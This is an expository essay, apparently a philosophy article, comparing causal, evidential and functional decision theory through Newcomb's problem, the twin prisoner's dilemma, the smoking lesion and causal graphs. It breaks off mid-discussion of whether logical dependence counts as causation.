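# Logical and physical causation in decision theory

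## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and two standard decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability if the agent takes that option, then adds up the products. It chooses the option with the largest total. The main rival theories all accept this rule, but they disagree about whether "if the agent takes that option" means "on learning that the agent takes it" or "as a result of the agent's taking it". In some problems the two readings favour opposite choices.

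Many of those problems involve a predictor, a person or machine that forecasts the agent's choice and fixes part of the outcome accordingly. If the predictor did both yesterday, today's choice cannot cause either. But a good forecast matches the choice, and presumably it would have matched a different choice if the agent had been going to make one. In what sense, then, can yesterday's prediction depend on today's choice?

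Some philosophers reply that the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's choice, or not in any sense that should matter to someone choosing. Others think the dependence is logical. They hold that the predictor worked out where the agent's reasoning would lead, so the forecast and the choice agree for the same reason that two people who add the same column of figures get the same total. Proponents offered this idea as a repair to two older theories, and its purpose is hard to see without knowing where those theories disagree.

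### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in box B if and only if it forecast one-boxing. Nozick asked his readers only to have enormous confidence in the predictor. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) specify that it has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows these rules and how reliable the predictor is.

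| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the outcomes the agent should expect on learning that she had done them. If she learns that she took one box, she should be 99% confident that the predictor foresaw it and filled box B. If she learns that she took both, she should be 99% confident that box B is empty. Treating dollars as units of value, the sums are:

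- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure when they work through EDT. That is a slip, and the correct $990,000 appears a few pages later in their calculation for their own theory.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would physically cause. The agent's choice cannot change whether box B contains the money, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which equals *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes. If she is thinking clearly, she also expects that the predictor foresaw this and that she will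 leave with $1,000.

The second calculation uses dominance reasoning: one option is better in every state of the world, so it is the one to choose. This reasoning can go badly wrong, as it does in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A student argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He wrongly treats the result as fixed, when studying would affect whether he passes. Everyone agrees that the student is wrong, but they disagree about whether the contents of box B in Newcomb's problem relate to the choice in the way that passing relates to studying.

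In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed the formula that became CDT's best-known form. EDT weights an outcome by P(S | A), the probability of state S *given* act A. Stalnaker instead weighted it by the probability of the conditional "if A *were* done, S would obtain". For someone about to choose, "if I were to take one box, box B would be full" is exactly as probable as "box B is full", because the act has no effect on the contents. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978 and drew the distinction between the two theories. They called the quantity that EDT maximises an act's "value", meaning how welcome news of the act would be, and reserved "utility" for how well the act serves the agent's goals.

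Lewis later gave a version without the conditionals. The agent assigns probabilities to complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, then averages each act's value across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Their probabilities are *p* and 1 − *p*, so taking both boxes is again worth $1,000 more.

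People tend to find one answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but they disagree about which one. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's comments on letters responding to an earlier *Scientific American* column. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. One-boxers mostly argued that people who reason their way to taking both boxes end up poor. Nozick thought this failed to answer defenders of dominance, who already believe they will end up with only $1,000 and still think that taking both is best. The standard causal reply is that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality. A causal theorist can grant that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, while insisting that one-boxing afterwards gives up $1,000.

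A few correspondents were willing to consider that the choice causes the earlier prediction, backwards in time. Newcomb thought a variant of the problem raised a special difficulty for them. In this variant, the predictor leaves a slip of paper in box B with an integer written on it, and the agent gets the million only if the integer is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if it forecasts one-boxing, so the choice would seem to determine whether a number is prime. Nozick replied on the backward causalist's behalf that the choice would affect which number the predictor wrote down, not whether that number was prime. That seems right, and it means the variant adds no new difficulty for backward causation. But very few people on either side want to base their argument on backward causation, and the interesting one-boxers are those who deny it and still leave box A behind.

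### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The twin prisoner's dilemma helps to show that Newcomb's problem isn't a puzzle about time, though the boxes and the predictor can make it look like one. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed prisoner's dilemma puzzles in 1950 as part of the RAND Corporation's game theory work, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker supplied the title and the version with prison sentences. In the twin version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations.

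A follower of CDT defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they both defect and get $1,000 each. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperating would be excellent evidence that her twin had cooperated too.

These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two problems differ only in inessential details. He described each prisoner's situation in three clauses: (1) I am offered a thousand, which I can take or leave; (2) I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I do; and (3) I will get the million if and only if you do not take *your* thousand. Newcomb's problem keeps the first two clauses and changes the third to "I will get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will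 not take my thousand."

Lewis closed that gap by reducing the prediction to its essential features. It need not come before the choice, because all parties agree that what matters is its causal independence from the choice, and making it early is just one way to ensure that. Nobody has to form a belief about the agent either. It is enough that the million depends on the result of some process, and that this result *could* warrant a prediction. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, or perhaps a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. But the easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, namely the other prisoner.

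Lewis argued that the argument still works when the other prisoner is a very poor replica of the agent, as an ordinary fellow prisoner would be. Let *q* be the agent's estimate of how reliably the process matches her choice, averaged over her two options, and let *r* be the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. EDT and CDT recommend different choices when *q* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, or 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Below that threshold, an EDT follower also takes the thousand, as CDT recommends.

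Lewis showed that people should answer the two problems in the same way, but the equivalence does not settle which answer is right. He would take the thousand in both, however alike the prisoners are and however sure they are of deciding alike. He also shifted attention from when the prediction is made to how it is made. If the predictor works by running something very like the agent, that process plays the role of the other prisoner. The agent's inability to change the past is then no longer the central issue, because the agent can't change what a twin does in the next room either.

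### Causal graphs and the do-operator

CDT needs a way to compute, from the agent's beliefs, what an act would bring about. Lewis and Stalnaker did this with conditionals and hypotheses. Yudkowsky and Soares use Judea Pearl's method, which is easier to formalise and appears in most later arguments about logical dependence. Pearl's method starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables would change if another variable were set from outside.

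A causal graph of Newcomb's problem needs only four variables: the agent's disposition (the state of mind the predictor studied), her act, the prediction and the payoff. Arrows run from the disposition to both the act and the prediction, and from each of these to the payoff. No arrow joins the act and the prediction. They match because the disposition is their common cause.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether she has a one-boxing disposition, and suppose that the disposition settles the act. EDT conditions on the act. Given that she takes one box, she can infer that she has the one-boxing disposition, and therefore that box B is 99% likely to be full. This inference runs backwards along one causal arrow, from the act to the disposition, and forwards along another, from the disposition to the contents of the box. It is legitimate because evidence about a cause is evidence about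 its other effects.

Pearl's do-operator instead removes the arrow that runs into the act, which here comes from the disposition. To compute do(act = one box), we set the act to "one box" and recompute only what lies downstream of it, which in this graph is the payoff. Without the arrow, the act provides no evidence about the disposition, so the disposition and the forecast both stay at even odds. Box B is therefore full with probability 0.5, and one-boxing has an expected payoff of $500,000. The same calculation for do(act = two boxes) gives $501,000.

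In symbols, the agent's beliefs factor as

P(disposition) × P(act | disposition) × P(prediction | disposition) × P(payoff | act, prediction),

and the operator deletes the second factor and fixes the act in the last. This is a physical intervention: it sets one event at one place and time and lets only the physical effects follow.

Someone has to draw the graph before applying the operator, and anyone who draws it with no path from act to prediction has already determined that CDT will recommend two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the graph matters to their argument only because it records this independence, and that any version of CDT with the same independence would give the same result. The graph therefore represents the causal theorist's position clearly, but it can't serve as an argument for it. A one-boxer who accepts all four arrows will still object that the surgery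 was done on the wrong thing.

### The smoking lesion and the case for a third relation

Judging by Newcomb's problem alone, one might conclude that following EDT makes more money. Many of Gardner's correspondents moved toward EDT by saying that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that otherwise one should use conditional probabilities. Nozick had formulated this position in his original essay, but rejected it because of cases like the following.

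A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. But choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he goes into baseball to make an early death less likely. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it's hard to disagree, because the son's choice is evidence about who his father is but cannot affect it.

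The version in general use is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does. Under EDT, refraining is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of CDT smokes, but a follower of EDT gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a lesion that she either has or hasn't got.

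The smoking lesion problem has the same figures and causal graph as Newcomb's problem, with the lesion replacing the disposition, smoking replacing taking the extra box, and cancer replacing the prediction. A rule that uses only conditional probabilities, or only these causal arrows, must therefore treat the two problems alike. This makes it awkward to want both to one-box and to smoke, as many people do. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. Refinements of EDT do not obviously avoid this choice. On Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", an agent who already notices her urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from giving in to it, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the same refinement also leads her to take both boxes.

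Causal theorists argue from the parallel that one-boxing is silly because refraining plainly is. Nozick, who himself favoured dominance in Newcomb's problem, warned against drawing that conclusion so quickly. Whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the parallel has to explain the difference in clarity in a way that doesn't justify different decisions.

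Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference is plain, because the predictor built a model of the agent and reasoned about what she would do, whereas the lesion did neither. They support this with a test that Yudkowsky had proposed earlier. In it, a follower of CDT is offered one binding commitment to take a single box, which takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast, and another to refrain from smoking. She will accept the first and decline the second, so the two problems must differ in some way that matters to decisions.

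They do, but a causal theorist can explain this particular difference without any new relation. A commitment made before the forecast causes the forecast, while no commitment removes a lesion. Once the agent is in front of the boxes, she can no longer influence the forecast causally. Someone who still wants her to take one box, and to smoke in the lesion problem, needs another relation. It has to be broader than causation as drawn in the graph, because it must connect her choice to the finished forecast, and to the twin in the next room, without any signal passing between them. It also has to be narrower than correlation, because it must exclude the lesion, however strong the correlation.

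The idea of such a relation is older than the graphs. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in which a person has an exact double in the other half, so that throwing a stone here ensures that a stone flies there. He called this "quasi-causing" and held that, although it is not true causation, it is just as good for getting things done. Two decades later, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* added variables for computations to causal networks, so that an agent could one-box in Newcomb's problem and still agree with causal decision theory in lesion cases. Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which applies Pearl's surgery to the output of the agent's decision algorithm instead of to her act.

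## Intervening on an algorithm's output instead of on an act

### Nodes for the results of computations

The variables that Yudkowsky added to causal graphs are easiest to understand in a case where nobody makes a choice. One calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at the same instant, so no signal can pass between them. An observer has inspected both machines, transistor by transistor, and is satisfied that they work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a 50% chance.

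Causal graphs obey the Markov condition. Once someone knows the values of a variable's direct causes, nothing else in the graph, apart from the variable's own effects, gives her any more information about it. This works well for a die roll posted to both places in sealed envelopes, because an observer who opens the envelopes knows everything that links the two places. But the observer of the calculators has already looked inside them, and she still doesn't know what the screens will show. In a graph with only physical variables, the two displays must now be independent for her. If she gives each answer a 50% chance, the chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, when it is obviously close to zero. In Yudkowsky's example, she might happily pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, or $1 for a similar ticket on 669,168 at Neptune,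 but she shouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if both happen.

His solution is to add a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Call the result *r*. The probability that Mongolia shows *m* and Neptune shows *n* is then

Σ over *r* of P(*r*) × P(*m* | *r*) × P(*n* | *r*).

For working calculators, a mismatched pair has probability 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0, and each of the two matching pairs has probability 50%. Nobody can observe the new node directly, so people learn its value from something physical connected to it, such as either screen, a third calculator, or long multiplication on paper.

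The node represents logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. The observer knows which numbers the machines will multiply, which settles the answer, but she hasn't worked it out. If she knew every consequence of her beliefs, she wouldn't need the node. Yudkowsky therefore claimed only that uncertainty about computations behaves like uncertainty about causes, so the same diagrams can represent both. He denied making a philosophical claim that numbers exist somewhere and push physical things around.

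He next gave an agent's own decision a node of this kind. Suppose that Andy's mind runs on a computer that can be copied exactly. At 7 a.m., experimenters copy him along with his surroundings, run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fill box B if and only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m., Andy chooses. An onlooker who had examined every detail of Andy at 7 a.m. but couldn't work out his choice would still expect it to match the copy's. As with the two calculators, the graph therefore needs a node for the result of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices.

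Yudkowsky then imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand of these games. When Bob sees a player take one box, he easily predicts that it holds a million dollars. On his own turn, he models his act as cut off from its causes and treats the contents of the box as independent of what he does. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, since Bob has dropped a model that fit a thousand games for one that makes him a special case.

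Bob can reasonably reply that he still expects to find box B empty after taking both boxes, so his predictions are no worse. He cuts the arrow only to work out what his act would bring about, and the best graph for forecasting need not be the best graph for that. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that someone can use his diagrams to get probabilities without adopting his rule for choosing, timeless decision theory. An agent who follows that rule works out how good the world would be if the computation she is now running returned each possible answer, and she gives the answer with the best outcome.

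Andy's predictor ran a perfect copy of him, but a predictor might take shortcuts. It might simulate Andy in many rooms with walls of different colours, none of them the colour of the real room, and find that he takes one box in 999 of 1,000 cases. For predictors like this, Yudkowsky draws an arrow directly from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability of error. The arrow points that way because changing Andy's computation would change the forecast, while tampering with the forecast wouldn't change Andy's choice. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong way to represent how one mathematical fact bears on another.

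### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind these arrows *subjunctive dependence*. In their terms, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. They explain this mostly through examples, which also involve calculators.

Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, possibly with quite different designs, are adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though a stray cosmic ray might spoil the result. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, which could be a common cause of the match. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore move one of them to the other side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic for themselves. The displays still match, and it would be a stretch to explain this by anything the two machines have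 in common except the sum.

Suppose a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. What she writes depends causally on the display. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. They conclude that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Their definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't quite cover this case, because the scribe isn't adding anything, but the case does pass the counterfactual test, since what she wrote would have been different if the display had been different.

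The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. Neither colour depends on the other in any way, so if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the Tokyo one would still have been pink.

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking and cancer have a real common cause, so their correlation is harder to rule out as dependence than a coincidence is. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) offers a closer test, in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and a predictor forecasts each person's choice only from her eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes, because the forecast would have been the same whatever her algorithm returned. In the same paper, a predictor who only looks up the agent's movements in a reliable appointment book does count as depending on her algorithm, because the entry results from what her algorithm returns.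 The cases differ in whether the forecast would change with the algorithm's output, and not necessarily in accuracy, since eye colour may be an excellent guide. For a real predictor, whether the forecast would change can depend on what counts as running an algorithm, which is unsettled.

A follower of FDT imagines the output of her decision function changing, along with everything that subjunctively depends on it, and holds the rest fixed. A follower of CDT imagines changing only her act and whatever it physically causes.

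Yudkowsky and Soares describe the contrast using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter "a". A follower of CDT sets a token, the movement of this body at this time, while a follower of FDT sets the type, which is what this function returns for this input wherever anything computes it. The slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The first section called the CDT operation a physical intervention. FDT instead uses a *logical intervention*, which sets the output of a computation and recomputes everything taken to depend on it.

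Logical intervention can require supposing something impossible, whereas physical intervention only supposes that a body moved differently, which it could have done. A function that returns "one box" for a given input could not have returned "two boxes" for it, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. FDT therefore relies on counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback.

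### The two formulas, and Newcomb's problem again

Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories in matching form:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E( V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x* )

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E( V | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*) )

*P* is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model, *G* is the graph of how they depend on one another, and *x* is what she has observed. ACT is the variable for what her body does, OBS the variable for her observations, and V the value of the outcome. E is the expected value of V. The do-operator works as before. "Argmax over *a*" means that the agent picks the available act *a* that maximizes the expected value.

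The quotation marks in the second formula replace the underlining that Yudkowsky and Soares use. On the left, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the agent's final answer. Inside the do-operator, the same expression in quotation marks names the variable that represents this answer in her model. She can ask what would follow from each possible value of the variable without knowing its actual value, so the formula isn't circular. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

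Newcomb's problem shows how the second formula works. Yudkowsky and Soares name their FDT agent Fiona. Her graph is the causal graph from the first section, with the output of her decision function replacing her disposition at the top. She has observed nothing relevant, so *x* can be omitted.

Fiona first sets the output to "one box". Her body takes one box, and the predictor, which is right 99% of the time, has very probably filled it. When she sets the output to "two boxes" instead, both the act and the likely forecast change. The expected values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as under EDT, so she takes one box. A follower of EDT gets these values by treating the act as evidence and reasoning back to its cause. Fiona only follows arrows forwards, as a follower of CDT does, but she starts one node higher, at the algorithm's output instead of the act.

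Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that Fiona might as well take the other $1,000 too. She knows that she follows FDT and can foresee the argument's conclusion, so she is nearly certain that she will take one box and 99% sure that it is full. They answer that she can't imagine taking both boxes without imagining her decision function returning "two boxes", and in that case the box would probably be empty. They compare imagining the act changing on its own to imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

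They use the same thought against dominance reasoning. Two-boxing is better in every state if we hold the contents of the box fixed while the act varies, but one-boxing does better if we instead hold fixed the link between forecast and choice. They conclude that each theory has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't decide between them. That seems right, but it also limits what the calculator comparison can show. A causal theorist imagines an act departing from the algorithm that produces it in order to isolate what the act contributes. She doesn't claim that this could really happen, and if she already thinks the act's contribution is the right thing to isolate, she won't see the imagined calculator's being broken as a problem.

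FDT disagrees with EDT on the smoking lesion problem. CDT and EDT could use the same graph for both problems, with the names changed, but Fiona can't. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she might be running either of two decision functions, one for people who love smoking and one for people who don't. The lesion determines which one she runs, and she can't tell by introspection. Her act therefore depends on the lesion and on what each function returns, but no arrow leads from either function's output to the lesion or the cancer. When she sets the output of the smoking-lover's function to "smoke", the chance *p* that she has the lesion doesn't change. Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, which is the chance that this function controls her act multiplied by what smoking is worth to her. Yudkowsky had treated a gene that makes people chew gum in much the same way, with the gene affecting which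 computation a person runs but not what that computation returns.

So Fiona one-boxes and smokes, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT recommends in its standard form. It is less clear how much credit the theory deserves, since the verdicts follow from an arrow that the paper includes in one graph and leaves out of the other. The paper doesn't rely heavily on the lesion problem, which it calls "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that is supposed to deter an EDT follower would disappear.

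### Acting as if one had not looked

The formulas also treat observations differently. CDT's formula conditions on OBS = *x*, so the agent updates her beliefs on what she sees and then compares acts. In FDT's formula, *x* appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets. If Fiona had seen something else, she would have set a different variable but computed with the same underlying probabilities.

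This makes no difference until the agent sees something that the predictor has influenced. Yudkowsky and Soares take their example, the transparent Newcomb problem, from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it forecast that the agent would leave box A behind *on seeing box B full*. Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. A follower of CDT compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. So does a follower of EDT, because her choice can't be evidence about contents that she can already see. The predictor can foresee this, so both of them will almost always find box B empty.

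Fiona sets what her function returns when it receives the observation "full". If it returns "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor gets this right and she collects the million, and a 1% chance that it gets this wrong, in which case she sees an empty box and takes both boxes for $1,000. Her expected payoff is $990,000 + $10 = $990,010. If her function returns "two boxes" instead, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected payoff of $10,010 + $990 = $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can already see the million. When she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which she probably never saw a full box.

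A rule like this is *updateless*. It picks the best policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation, from the standpoint before the observation and without conditioning on it. (FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares write it picks only the policy's act for the current observation, though they say that they prefer a version that ranges over whole policies. For the problems in their paper it makes no difference.)

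Many people find it absurd to leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. If she follows CDT or EDT, she will have nothing to gain by paying once she is in the city. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. People often think that paying is rational, yet the problem has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, with the rescue in place of the full box. Yudkowsky and Soares think people react differently because of how the two stories are told.

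They also point out that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 behind, or to pay the driver, if they could. An updateless agent does what she would have bound herself to do, without having to bind herself in advance. The causal theorist can give the same reply here as in Newcomb's problem, that it can be wise to bind oneself to an act that one has no reason to do when the time comes.

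### A graph that nobody knows how to learn

Every FDT calculation so far has started from a graph that somebody supplied. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the agent's beliefs about how things would be if it were true, but they acknowledged that they didn't know how to define one, so they made the graph an input to the theory. If the graph correctly shows what changes with a computation's output, Pearl's ordinary do-operator is enough to calculate the effects of setting that output.

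CDT needs a graph too, but for causal structure the authors can point to Pearl's account of how people discover it by observation and experiment. They say that no comparable account exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and that it isn't clear whether Pearl's framework can accommodate one. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms. If a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two outputs should still change together, but nobody has worked out in general how close the approximation must be.

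*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares decision theories by asking what experiment would provide the information each one needs. A follower of EDT only has to observe similar agents facing the same problem and record their choices and payoffs. A follower of CDT needs a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns each agent an act at random and records the payoff. The assignment has to come from outside the system so that the predictor can't foresee it. Such a trial would be hard to arrange, but it is clear what the experimenter would be doing.

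It isn't clear how an experimenter could perform a logical intervention. They could rewrite the program on every machine that runs it, but the machines would then be running a different function, and the original function's output would be unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues concluded in 2023 that FDT has "an epistemic problem". They could not say, even in principle, how its followers would find out what they need to know, and they thought the answer would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

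The results of actual choices can't help much either. Yudkowsky observed that no outcome could refute EDT, CDT or his own theory, because whatever follows a choice will fit all three theories' predictions for that choice. They differ on what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. This hardly matters in the standard puzzles, where the reader is told whether the predictor modelled the agent or looked at her eyes and can draw the arrows accordingly, but an agent outside a puzzle isn't given that information.

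### Two graphs of one dilemma

MacDermott and colleagues also ask what the arrows in a causal model mean. They say a model has to specify how to set each variable and how to measure it. Usually both are so obvious that nobody mentions them, but the twin prisoner's dilemma is an exception.

In this version, the agent and her twin are programs with identical source code. A compiler turns each copy into a policy. The agent knows that the two policies will be the same, but she can learn what they are only by deciding. What would it mean to change her policy?

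Intervening on the output of an agent's algorithm could mean altering the physical result of compiling her own copy of the source code. That changes what she does without affecting her twin. The graph then has one arrow from the source code to her policy and another to the twin's, with no arrow between the two policies, which match because the source code is their common cause.

The intervention could also mean changing how the source code compiles in every case. That would affect the twin too, so the graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal model. They point the arrow that way because they model the situation from the agent's point of view, and they mention that one could also picture the two policies as causing each other.

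Under either graph, someone who only observed the two programs would see policies that always agree. The graphs differ only in what happens when somebody sets one of the policies, and they differ there because "setting" means a different operation in each. Asking which graph is right for the twin dilemma is therefore pointless until we specify which operation we mean. Specifying the operation doesn't settle which one an agent should consider when deciding what to do.

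The distinction lets MacDermott and colleagues take FDT apart. In their graphs, each ordinary variable has a parent that stands for the mechanism behind it, and the mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy. A theory can evaluate acts in the light of what the agent has observed (they call this "updateful"), or it can evaluate policies without conditioning on the observation. It can also compute expected value in three ways: by treating the choice as evidence, by physical intervention, or by logical intervention. That makes six theories, which give these answers:

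| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Followers of updateless CDT take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, as Fiona does, but their reasoning needs no logical arrows. The predictor's forecast depends physically on the agent's policy, since a different policy at the time the predictor studied her would have led to a different forecast. Someone who evaluates policies instead of acts can therefore follow physical arrows from her policy to the contents of box B. For the same reason, before the forecast is made, even a follower of CDT would accept a binding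 commitment to take one box. But no physical path leads from one twin's compiled policy to the other's, so a follower of updateless CDT defects against her twin.

Updateful FDT has the opposite problem. Its followers cooperate with a twin, but they take both boxes once they can see the million. Logical arrows alone are therefore not enough for the transparent Newcomb problem, and updatelessness combined with physical intervention is not enough for the twin dilemma. In the original Newcomb's problem, adding either logical arrows or updatelessness to CDT is enough. That makes it the least useful of the three for judging whether logical dependence is needed, which is a little surprising because it is the usual example given in favor of logical dependence.

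Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems, and agents can follow it without knowing any logical graph because it uses only correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. On their account, it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Cooperation with a twin therefore requires logical arrows only if one also accepts the causal theorists' view that mere evidence is no reason to act.

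The physical route to one-boxing moves the point of intervention back to a policy that was already in place when the predictor made its forecast. A causal theorist can object that an agent standing in front of the boxes has no more control over yesterday's policy than over yesterday's forecast. The route also works only if the predictor examined that policy. If the predictor had instead compiled a second copy of the agent's source code and watched what it did, the physical graph would have the same shape as in the twin dilemma, and a follower of updateless CDT would take both boxes.

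She could get around this by moving the intervention back again, to the source code before anyone copied it, since a change there would physically affect both copies. But two agents who arrived at the same algorithm independently, like the calculators on opposite sides of the universe, have no shared original to change. If one's choice depends on the other's, the dependence can only be logical.

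## Whether logical dependence is a kind of causation

A follower of FDT calculates with logical dependencies the same way Pearl calculates with causal ones. If logical dependence guides choice in the way that causation does, it may be an odd kind of causation. CDT, properly understood, would then recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

The answer may be different for the agent's act (a particular movement of her body) than for the output of her algorithm, because only the output has an arrow to the forecast in FDT's graph.

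### Three accounts of causation

On Lewis's account, an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if the two are distinct and *e* would have been less likely without *c*. "Distinct" means that the events are not identical and neither is part of the other. The act and the forecast are clearly distinct in this sense.

It is less obvious whether the forecast would have been different, because people hear the question in two ways. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone who takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. It sounds true that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. It also sounds true that if she had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two, and she would have nothing. We reach the first answer by reasoning back from a different choice to whatever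 must have led to it, and the second by holding everything fixed except the choice and what it influences.

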